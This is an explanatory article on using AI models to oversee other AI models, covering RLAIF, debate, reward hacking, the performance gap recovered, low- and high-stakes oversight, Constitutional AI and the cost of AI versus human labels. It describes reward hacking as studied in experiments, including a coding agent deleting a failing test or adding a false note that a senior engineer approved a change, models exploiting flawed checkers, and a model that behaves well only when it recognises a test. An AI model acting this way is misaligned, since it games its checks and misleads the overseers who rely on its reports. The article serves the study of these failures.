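# Using one AI model to oversee another: what experiments show about training costs and safety guarantees

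## What it means for one model to oversee another

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. The checking model may label examples for the other to learn from, grade its answers, argue against them, or review its work before anyone relies on it. A model or person in this role is called the *overseer*, and the model whose outputs are examined is the *policy*. The overseer is often the weaker of the two. It can save a great deal of human labour and still miss a single seriously harmful output, so evidence that a method is cheap or trains good models is not by itself evidence that it is safe.

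### Policies, rewards and judges

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Its policy is the rule that picks the actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it learns something like "on below 70, off above" without anyone programming that rule.

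For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature and the complete reply to the switch. The whole reply usually gets one reward, and producing that number is the difficult part. If the task is a maths problem, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the known correct one, which researchers call the *ground truth*. There is no such program for checking whether an explanation was clear or advice was wise.

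Human feedback was the early solution. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then use its predictions to train the policy. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent.

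Developers can also replace the reward model with a language model, called a *judge*, that reads each reply during training and gives a verdict, which becomes the reward. A judge that isn't updated while the policy trains is a *frozen judge*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems using a smaller frozen judge, which judged every solution eight separate times. Six favourable verdicts out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. They chose a weak judge because they expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next.

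### Where the overseer can sit

Suppose an online shop applies a discount code twice, and the shop's programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run programs) to fix the bug. The agent submits its fix as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main code. A second model could have been involved at four points in this process.

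The overseer could label data before the agent's training. Developers collect pairs of candidate fixes for the same bug, and the overseer marks the better one in each pair. If the agent learns directly from a fixed set of these labels, it may copy the overseer's mistakes, but it cannot search for new ones. It can if developers use the labels to train a reward model and then train the agent against that model.

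An overseer that grades an agent's work during training is exposed in the same way from the start. The agent attempts thousands of fixes, the overseer grades each one, and training shifts the agent towards whatever the overseer grades highly.

A third possibility is to help the judge by adding a *critic*, which reads the fix and objects, say, that the discount still applies twice if the customer reloads the basket. The judge then sees the fix and the objection together. If developers also train the critic and reward it for persuading the judge, the method is called *debate*. In the version that Kenton and colleagues built, the solver's reward is the share *r* of verdicts in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so one side gains what the other loses. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the solver's first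 answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic is needed only during training.

Finally, the overseer can check the agent's work once training is over and the shop is using it, by reading pull requests and leaving comments. This is already routine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's cloud agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system, which runs on nearly every change at the company. It raised the share of changes that receive substantive comments from 16% to 54%, and a person still approves the changes. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews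 of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) studied changes that AI agents both wrote and reviewed. They call this "closed-loop" review, but caution that a person may also have looked at the changes without appearing in their data.

A good overseer in one of these places can be a bad one in another. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a grader used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, and that false alarms matter less there. Programmers, however, soon ignore a deployed reviewer that is often wrong. For deployment they therefore weigh each possible comment by its expected value:

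P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a review comment has a 60% chance of being right. It would save an hour if right, takes ten minutes to check, and wastes another twenty if wrong. Its expected value is 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. A remark about a misspelt note in the code, with the same odds but only five minutes to save, is worth 3 − 10 − 8 = −15 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using the same verifier for both training and review. An agent trained heavily against that verifier may pick up over-cautious or stylised habits that make its code harder to review later.

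### Why people cannot do all the checking

The research field behind these methods is called *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as "the ability to provide reliable supervision" that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance. The supervision can be labels, rewards or critiques. According to the reference page *Scalable Oversight* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, the supervisors are often AIs weaker than the one they supervise.

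The most mundane reason to have one model oversee another is the volume of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that target in ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate at which developers later had to undo changes stayed flat, so this measure showed no harm from the reduced human attention.

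Length is a separate problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A person would need about fifty hours to read one million tokens at an ordinary pace.

A fast AI reader deals with both of these problems, but it does not obviously help with work that is too hard to understand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model far beyond human ability that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model is answering questions about it honestly. An AI overseer weaker than the model it oversees may be no better than people at judging these things.

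The main reason for hope is that finding a fault can take less skill and effort than producing faultless work. A model often has to search widely to write a correct change, but it may be able to refute one with a good guess about where the change breaks and a test of that guess. Trębacz and colleagues found some support for this. Their reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. But as they cut the reviewer's token budget, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also left out bugs that nobody had found.

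### Testing an overseer against hidden answers

When nobody can check a model's work, nobody can directly check whether its overseer judged that work correctly. Bowman and colleagues address this problem with a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use any technique they like to get reliable work out of the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts grade the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Researchers can repeat the experiment with better techniques, looking for one that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, since no experts will be able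 to grade the tasks that eventually matter.

When a test has an answer key, the key can stand in for the experts. Bowman and colleagues did this with two sets of multiple-choice questions and hired five people for each set. Their experiment shows how easily the sandwich setup can fail, because in each group one person working alone beat the model's best score. The researchers left both people out of the results because they did not lack the knowledge or skill the model was meant to supply. The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question. This helped the participants learn which tactics worked, but it removed one of the hardest parts of the real problem, which is deciding without feedback when a method is good enough to trust.

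Experiments with AI overseers still keep the correct answers hidden, but they use models in place of people. Burns and colleagues gave a small model the non-experts' role and had it label data for a much larger one. Kenton and colleagues had their weak judge grade the policy's maths while a separate program compared the policy's answers with the correct ones. The researchers saw the program's results, but the judge and the policy did not.

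Even so, the correct answers can influence the results through the researchers' choices. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their results with the ground truth many times while improving their methods. To guard against this, they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Kenton and colleagues raise the question of when to stop training. Researchers who have the correct answers can choose the point when accuracy peaks, but a developer without them can't tell when that happens.

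### Reward hacking and the performance gap recovered

Hidden answers are most useful for catching *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines this, for AI agents, as getting high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation instead of through the intended task. The shop's coding agent might delete the test that its fix fails, or write in a code comment that a senior engineer has already approved the change. If the judge gives such changes higher scores, training makes them more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

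AI overseers are exposed to this because, as a rule of thumb from Lambert has it, human labels tend to be noisy but fairly unbiased, while AI labels tend to be consistent but biased. A lucky verdict caused by noise will probably not recur on the next attempt, but a policy can exploit a consistent bias every time. The harder the training searches for high scores, which researchers call *optimisation pressure*, the more likely it is to find such a bias. Lambert explains that the usual way to limit this is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. A heavier penalty limits hacking but also limits how much the policy can learn.

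When a model hacks its judge, the judge's reward keeps rising while the model's accuracy against the hidden answers levels off and then falls. A developer without the hidden answers sees only the rising reward.

To compare methods, researchers often report a single number, the *performance gap recovered*. Burns and colleagues introduced it, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept their definition:

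performance gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak overseer's score. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and the result is the same model's score after training on the overseer's labels. If these are 60%, 80% and 70%, the method has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. This fraction would be 1 if the strong model scored as well with the weak labels as with the correct ones, and negative if it scored below its overseer.

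The share of the gap recovered depends on the choice of floor and ceiling. If the strong model already scored 68% before this training, and a researcher used that score as the floor, the same 70% would recover only a sixth of the gap. With the original floor, if longer training on correct answers raised the ceiling to 90%, the share recovered would fall from half to a third.

Published figures for the share of the gap recovered use different floors. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, taking as their floor the best accuracy the policy reached when it trained against the same judge with no critic. The policy reached 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The judge on its own solved 66.7% of the problems. If that is the floor, as in the definition that Burns and colleagues gave, the same experiment recovers about 76%.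 The 45% figure is the better guide to what the critic added, and the 76% figure to how far the policy got beyond its judge. The 45% figure is also sensitive to small errors. Its gap is less than five points wide, so an error of one point in the 74.7% would shift it by about 21 percentage points.

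## Cheaper labels, training that works and a limit on harm

The share of the gap recovered measures how well a model learned from an imperfect overseer, but not what the oversight cost or how much harm the model could still do. Someone who says that oversight "works" may mean that it made checking cheaper, made training succeed, or put a limit on harm, and each claim needs its own evidence.

To show that an AI overseer makes labeling cheaper, researchers have to test whether people catch more bad outputs with it than without it in the same number of hours. To show that training works, they have to train a policy against the overseer and then compare the policy's outputs with the ground truth. A limit on harm is much harder to establish, because it has to hold for outputs that nobody has examined and for a policy whose outputs are designed to get past the overseer.

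### What an hour of checking buys

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the central case for oversight is an AI system that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all thoroughly, even though they could understand any one of them given enough time. Discussions of scalable oversight often imagine instead a system whose actions are too subtle for any human to understand. In his view, the purpose of an AI overseer is to get better checking out of each hour of human time.

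Developers in this position must limit the time they spend reviewing each action. Suppose a company has 100 reviewer-hours a week and its coding agents submit 2,000 changes, which leaves three minutes per change. In that time a reviewer may notice a missing test, but probably won't find a well-hidden security hole that the same person could find in two days. Shlegeris thinks this difference will matter a great deal for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which may not be much smarter than people. If a developer spent all its review time on one dangerous action by such a system, it would probably recognise the danger, but it may well miss it in the time available for each action.

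One way to make limited review time go further is to have a cheap AI model choose what people review. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a scheme in which an AI auditor screens every answer. A slower and more expensive judge, who may be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the auditor flags 100 of the company's 2,000 changes, and people also review 2% of the other 1,900, they have 138 changes to read and about 43 minutes for each.

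The random share is used to estimate how many bad changes the auditor misses. People review 38 of the 1,900 unflagged changes, or one in 50, so finding one bad change suggests that there are about 50 among the 1,900. This estimate is very rough because the sample is so small. It also depends on the judge's verdicts, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes too.

An overseer's labels can also arrive too late, which Shlegeris distinguishes from producing too few labels for the money. If a potentially catastrophic action needs approval before an agent takes it, the agent may have to wait. Late labels also make continuous training less effective.

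The best way to spend the budget may change as models improve. If larger models learn more from each example, developers might do better with far fewer labels of much higher quality. Researchers could then still produce some labels themselves, but only slowly. Shlegeris compares this to writing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Researchers can write them, but each one takes a while, so they can't quickly test every change they make to a model.

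A developer therefore needs to know more than the low price of an AI label. It also matters how many errors the labels miss, how much time people lose to false alarms, and how long the agents wait. An ordinary experiment can measure all of this by planting known faults in some work, giving reviewers a fixed amount of time, and comparing their results with and without the AI overseer. But the faults in such an experiment don't change, whereas in training the policy changes in response to the overseer.

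### Whether correction can keep up

A flawed overseer doesn't necessarily ruin training if people keep correcting it. Two researchers debated how far this holds in the comments on a post about the board game Go, *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* (2023). The post describes a program that its authors trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program got KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then captured the group. It won 72% of its games against a strongly superhuman version of KataGo. An amateur player who studied the trick could use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

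The post warned that AI overseers may have similar weaknesses, which could lead to reward hacking. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this is mainly a problem of sample efficiency, meaning how much labelled data the training needs. In ordinary training from human feedback, the policy may discover a kind of output that the reward model overrates. People then label some of the policy's new outputs and mark that kind as bad. Developers retrain the reward model on these labels, so it stops overrating those outputs, and training continues until the policy finds another kind that it overrates. With each flaw, developers need new human labels sooner than they otherwise would.

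Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the Go result, mostly agreed about this ordinary case. At worst, he wrote, training would never settle, and the policy would "bounce from one adversarial example to another". Such a policy would be useless but probably not very dangerous. Gleave and Greenblatt still disagreed about the cost. Greenblatt saw a straightforward engineering problem that companies already have commercial reasons to work on. Gleave thought that on harder tasks, the amount of data needed might grow exponentially with an exploitable overseer but only linearly with a robust one. Exponential growth would soon exceed any developer's labeling budget.

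Experiments partly support the correction argument. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a reward model in each of four rounds, using new preferences about the latest policy's outputs. A much larger reward model supplied these preferences in place of human labellers. The retrained reward models became harder to exploit, and did best when the researchers kept the labels from every earlier round. But the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth whichever method they used.

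When correct labels are scarce, it matters which outputs receive them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, started with a small coding model that already cheated on about a quarter of its attempts, producing code that passed a weak check but failed the full tests. They ran the full tests on up to a third of the accepted attempts, meaning those that passed the weak check, and penalised any cheating they found. When they chose problems at random and tested all the accepted attempts at each, cheating rose to between 36% and 52% of attempts, compared with 53% without audits. When they started with the problems where the fewest attempts had passed, cheating almost disappeared within about ten training steps, and they needed about half as many full tests.

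The difference comes from how the model learns. It makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training rewards each attempt relative to the other 15. A successful cheat gets its largest boost when few other attempts pass, so catching cheats on those problems does the most good. The penalty also mattered, since in a related comparison, targeting the same kind of problems was no better than choosing at random when a caught cheat only scored as a failed attempt. When Li and colleagues could test only a tenth of the accepted attempts, targeting failed unless they also made each correction about three times as strong.

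Even correct labels can fail to repair a reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that developers retrain the reward model on outputs the policy writes, so the policy influences what the reward model learns next. Standard training methods ignore this influence. The policy can fill the new data with outputs that the reward model misjudges, and retraining on them can reinforce the errors. In small experiments, this reinforcement was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Penalizing the policy's influence over the reward model prevented it.

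*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), the paper behind the post, reports that KataGo's core weakness also persisted in versions trained specifically to resist the attack.

The correction argument doesn't apply to a frozen judge, because nobody updates it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains an early example from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted.

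*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that more data from a fixed checker cannot solve this problem in general. A checker that accepts every correct answer could give the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Training would run identically and leave identical records in both cases. Nobody can tell from those records which case they are in, so no adjustment based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Knowledge from elsewhere, such as what a correct answer must look like, can distinguish the two cases.

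Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

An audit like this requires someone who knows the right answer. Gleave saw this as the main gap in Greenblatt's argument, because scalable oversight is meant for outputs that people can't judge, so they can't correct the overseer's mistakes about them. The best reply he could think of was to train the overseer to copy human judgements, including "I don't know", and then use a method such as debate on the uncertain cases. The overseer would still have to recognise that it should be unsure about a deceptive output, which Gleave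 regarded as a hard, unsolved problem.

Using a perfect checker in only some training steps may restore a model's accuracy without stopping it from exploiting flaws in the usual checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. With some flaws, the model stopped improving early, and using a perfect checker in every tenth training step mostly solved this. With a more damaging flaw, the model's accuracy collapsed, and preventing this required the perfect checker in every second step. In most cases the model kept exploiting the flaw and learned to combine this with correct reasoning, so a developer who saw only the improved accuracy would not know that the exploit was still there.

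### Low stakes and high stakes

All these forms of correction come after a mistake. If the online shop's coding agent deletes the customer records and every backup, a better reward model next week will not restore them.

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguished between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is *low-stakes* if any small set of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A setting is *high-stakes* if a single mistake can do serious, irreversible harm. In a low-stakes setting, a system may behave badly for a while after it receives unfamiliar inputs, but retraining adapts it before the losses become large.

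Christiano also gave a more formal definition. Let T be the number of decisions and ρ the most that any one of them can cost. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take a decision into account. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what its developers intend, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

If a bad decision costs at most $100 and the delay is ten decisions, the formula limits the total loss over a million decisions to $1 million, or $1 each, ignoring a constant factor. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is $10 million, or ten cents each. The average falls because the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But if one bad decision could cost $1 billion, the limit over the first million decisions would be $10 trillion, too high to offer any protection.

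Christiano argued that continued training could meet this goal if developers had a perfect way to score decisions. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this kind for a simpler class of learning problems. Christiano gave reasons to expect a similar bound for neural networks but did not prove one. Perfect scoring is the larger assumption, because scoring decisions correctly is the overseer's job.

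A bad overseer is still unsafe when the stakes are low. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand the steps, because things would gradually get worse and nobody could object to any particular change.

The distinction also shows why an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the shop's AI reviewer wrongly approves 100 of 100,000 changes, an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake costs $200 to find and undo, the total is $20,000. If one of those mistakes instead deletes the customer records, at a cost of $50 million, the total is about 2,500 times as large, but the error rate is the same.

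### Why a low error rate is not a limit

In a high-stakes setting a developer needs a worst-case bound, a justified limit that holds even if the policy is trying to defeat the overseer. Random testing gives a much weaker kind of assurance. Suppose a company checks 10,000 randomly chosen actions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is 5% when

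p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.03%. That still allows about 3,000 failures in ten million actions. The company would need about 30 million checks without a failure to bring the limit down to one in ten million.

This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every failure it sees. If it recognises only half, the limit doubles to about 0.06%, or 6,000 failures in ten million actions. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use; a model that could recognise tests and behaved well only in them would pass them all.

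Researchers at ARC, Christiano's organisation, are looking for an alternative to sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of them, explains that they want to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model's internal workings, without having to observe one. They try never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For simple networks with randomly chosen weights, they already have an estimator that beats sampling on average. They do not yet know how to handle the structure that training puts into a real model.

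Testing random outputs also leaves out the effect of searching for outputs that the overseer likes. Suppose 1% of a model's candidate outputs are wrong but would get past the overseer. If the model produces one candidate, the chance of such an error is 1%. If it produces 100 independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them is such an error is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 500 candidates the chance is above 99%.

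A search can find such a candidate without choosing it. If the overseer also accepts every correct output, and the model submits the first accepted candidate, the chance that the submission is wrong depends on how often the model is right. About one accepted output in 21 is wrong on a problem where 20% of the model's candidates are correct, but half are wrong on a harder problem where only 1% are correct. The danger is greater if the overseer scores the wrong outputs above the correct ones, because a search for the best score will then pick the wrong ones. Training against the same overseer makes this worse.

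A learned reward can therefore look accurate before training and still lead to a bad policy. For example, a reward model might be wrong about only 100 of a million outputs from the shop's untrained agent, an error rate of 0.01%. Suppose all 100 contain a false note that a senior engineer has approved the change, and the reward model gives them its top score. Training can then produce an agent that writes this note every time, and the reward model will be wrong about nearly everything it grades.

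Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given set of conditions, a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. But for any error rate a developer accepts, there are realistic distributions of data on which a reward model can meet that standard and still lead to a bad policy. This happens because the developer measures the error on one distribution of outputs, and training then moves the policy to another. They showed that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point.

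Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Developers fit it to the outputs of the initial policy, but as the policy changes, that fit is no longer the best available. Even with unlimited preference data and training, the process may never reach the best policy.

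The harm depends on the kinds of error the overseer makes, especially its largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats each score as the sum of an output's true value and an independent error. If very large errors are rare enough and true value has no ceiling, selecting for ever higher scores also selects for ever higher true value. If large errors are more common, scores can rise without true value rising, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not solve this problem.

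In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker's average error rate predicted little about how well training worked. Random false verdicts mostly slowed training. Consistent false approvals did more damage, and the amount of damage depended on which answers they rewarded. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with the word, followed it with mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy stopped improving at a middling level. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

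In another comparison, one checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and a second accepted only those that were off in one direction. The second checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model steadily in that direction.

### Five questions to ask about a result

1. Did the researchers have the correct answers? Without them, it is hard to tell a policy that has become more accurate from one that has become more persuasive. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that a larger or more varied set of judges does not restore trust when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one.

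2. Did training or selection optimise against the overseer? An accuracy figure from a fixed set of examples applies to outputs like those examples, and optimisation may produce very different ones.

3. Did anyone try to defeat the overseer? KataGo could beat the best human players and still lose to an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. An overseer that has faced only ordinary outputs may have a similar flaw.

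4. How much more capable was the policy than the overseer? A method that works across a small gap may fail across a larger one. The problems need not be advanced for the overseer to fail, either: *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges working without examples were easy to exploit on school-level maths.

5. What happens after one miss? If people can notice the mistake, undo it and retrain, a low average error rate may be good enough. If the first serious mistake is irreversible, the developer needs a limit that covers it in advance.

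## AI feedback in place of human labels

The saving from an AI overseer is easiest to see in preference labels. Training a chat assistant from human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two replies is better. If the developer later changes its definition of "better", it has to collect many of them again.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The people who labelled its training data had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would explain its objections instead, replacing all human labels about harm with a "constitution" of short written principles. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical,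 polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The method starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The researchers gave this model prompts written to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then told the model to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply to remove it. In its revision, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers used 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They then took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it to imitate the revised replies, along with some ordinary helpful ones.

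The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, skipping the criticism made almost no difference. Bai and colleagues kept it because it might show how the model reasons, though an inaccurate criticism is a poor guide to the model's reasoning.

In the second stage, a model does the human labellers' job. The newly trained assistant writes two replies to each provocative prompt. A separate *feedback model* then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits one randomly chosen principle. The label records the probability the feedback model gives each option, so a close call can enter the data as 60–40 instead of as a clear win. This stage produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, which made up more than 40% of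 the total. They trained a reward model on the mixture, then trained the assistant against that reward model.

In another experiment, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. It was then almost always close to certain, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting every probability to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

To test the assistants, crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers converted these into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a larger gap means the higher-rated player wins more often. The assistants trained with AI feedback scored significantly higher for harmlessness than those trained with human feedback, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. They were almost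 never evasive.

This comparison favoured the AI-trained assistants in one respect. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The rival assistant was trained on older human labels, from when labellers rewarded evasion, so the crowdworkers judged it by a standard it had not been trained to meet. The result is good evidence that a developer can change an assistant's behaviour by rewriting a short list of principles, but weaker evidence that AI labels beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

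Training for too long against the reward model also made some assistants overly harsh, or led them to assure people who had asked about terrorism or racism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI and human labels side by side

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained some models on human preference labels and others on AI labels for the same kinds of data. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 labelled the data, and the models being trained were the smallest version. People then compared the trained models' responses with those of a baseline model that had learned from examples without reinforcement learning.

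| What people judged | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 64% | 78% | 91% |

The differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant on the first two tasks, but AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. The adjustment for length matters because both kinds of training made the summaries longer, by about a fifth or more, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. The adjustment removed around half of the apparent gain over the baseline on summaries, but human and AI labels still performed about equally well.

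The AI labels matched the human choice on 78% of the summary pairs. The test included only pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which makes agreement easier. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the rate at which human labellers agree with each other, which is about 73–77%. When the task was to pick the more helpful reply, agreement reached only 69%, even with the best instructions tested.

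The order of the two candidates also influenced the labels. When the researchers swapped the order, the large labeller chose the same position again in 18% of cases, and the smallest one in 56%. They therefore asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the answers.

This doubles the price of an AI label, but it was still low. At the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4, with 830 tokens of instructions and text to read and 61 tokens of reasoning to write, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of one label as

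2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

A person had to read about 304 words per comparison, and Google's labelling service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, so each human label cost about $0.67. For the 92,000 comparisons in the summary data, that is about $62,000 for human labels, against $5,500 for AI ones. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers, hiring experts or setting up the AI system. Lambert's 2026 prices imply that human labels now cost more than a hundred times as much as AI labels, up from eleven times.

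People liked policies trained on cheap AI labels as much as those trained on human labels, even though the reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate at predicting human preferences, by five points on summaries and eight on helpful replies. In another test, Lee and colleagues compared two ways of instructing the AI labeller. The simpler instructions led to a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the summaries from the policy trained on the other labels 59% of the time. A developer who chose between labels by checking the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples would have ended up with the policy people liked less.

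### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer can use AI and human labels together. Lee and colleagues added AI labels to the human ones for summaries and found no improvement, possibly because their human data set was already large.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how the best mixture of cheap and correct labels depends on the budget. They used questions about everyday situations, science and short texts, put in yes-or-no form so that guessing scores 50%. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a less reliable one costs $0.10. The cheap labels came from a small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained a model with eight billion parameters, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

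With $65, a developer in this position can buy 65 correct labels or 650 cheap ones. The table shows the best mix at four budgets, averaged over three sets of questions. The numbers of labels are approximate, calculated from the prices and the best share of cheap labels.

| Budget | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels | What the money buys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 650 cheap | 70% |
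| $257 | 90% | 1,220 cheap, 135 correct | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 420 cheap, 980 correct | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 correct | 87% |

At $65, the money runs out before the model has learned all it can from cheap labels, so the whole budget is best spent on them. At $257, the developer can afford enough cheap labels that more would add little, but correct labels can fix some of the mistakes that remain. Cheap labels make up nine in ten of this mixture but slightly less than half of its cost. At $1,025, they take only about $42 of the budget, and on a slightly different group of five question sets they were no longer worth buying. At $4,097, correct labels alone are enough.

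A developer can also choose which examples get correct labels. Mallen and Belrose tried labeling the questions the model was least sure about after its first round of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and made no difference at the two larger budgets. This method also requires waiting for new labels halfway through training. Including two worked examples in every prompt helped more when money was short, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65.

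On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 correct labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but did not reliably do the same for an eight-billion-parameter model. This is some support for Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of stronger models might do better with fewer, more expensive labels.

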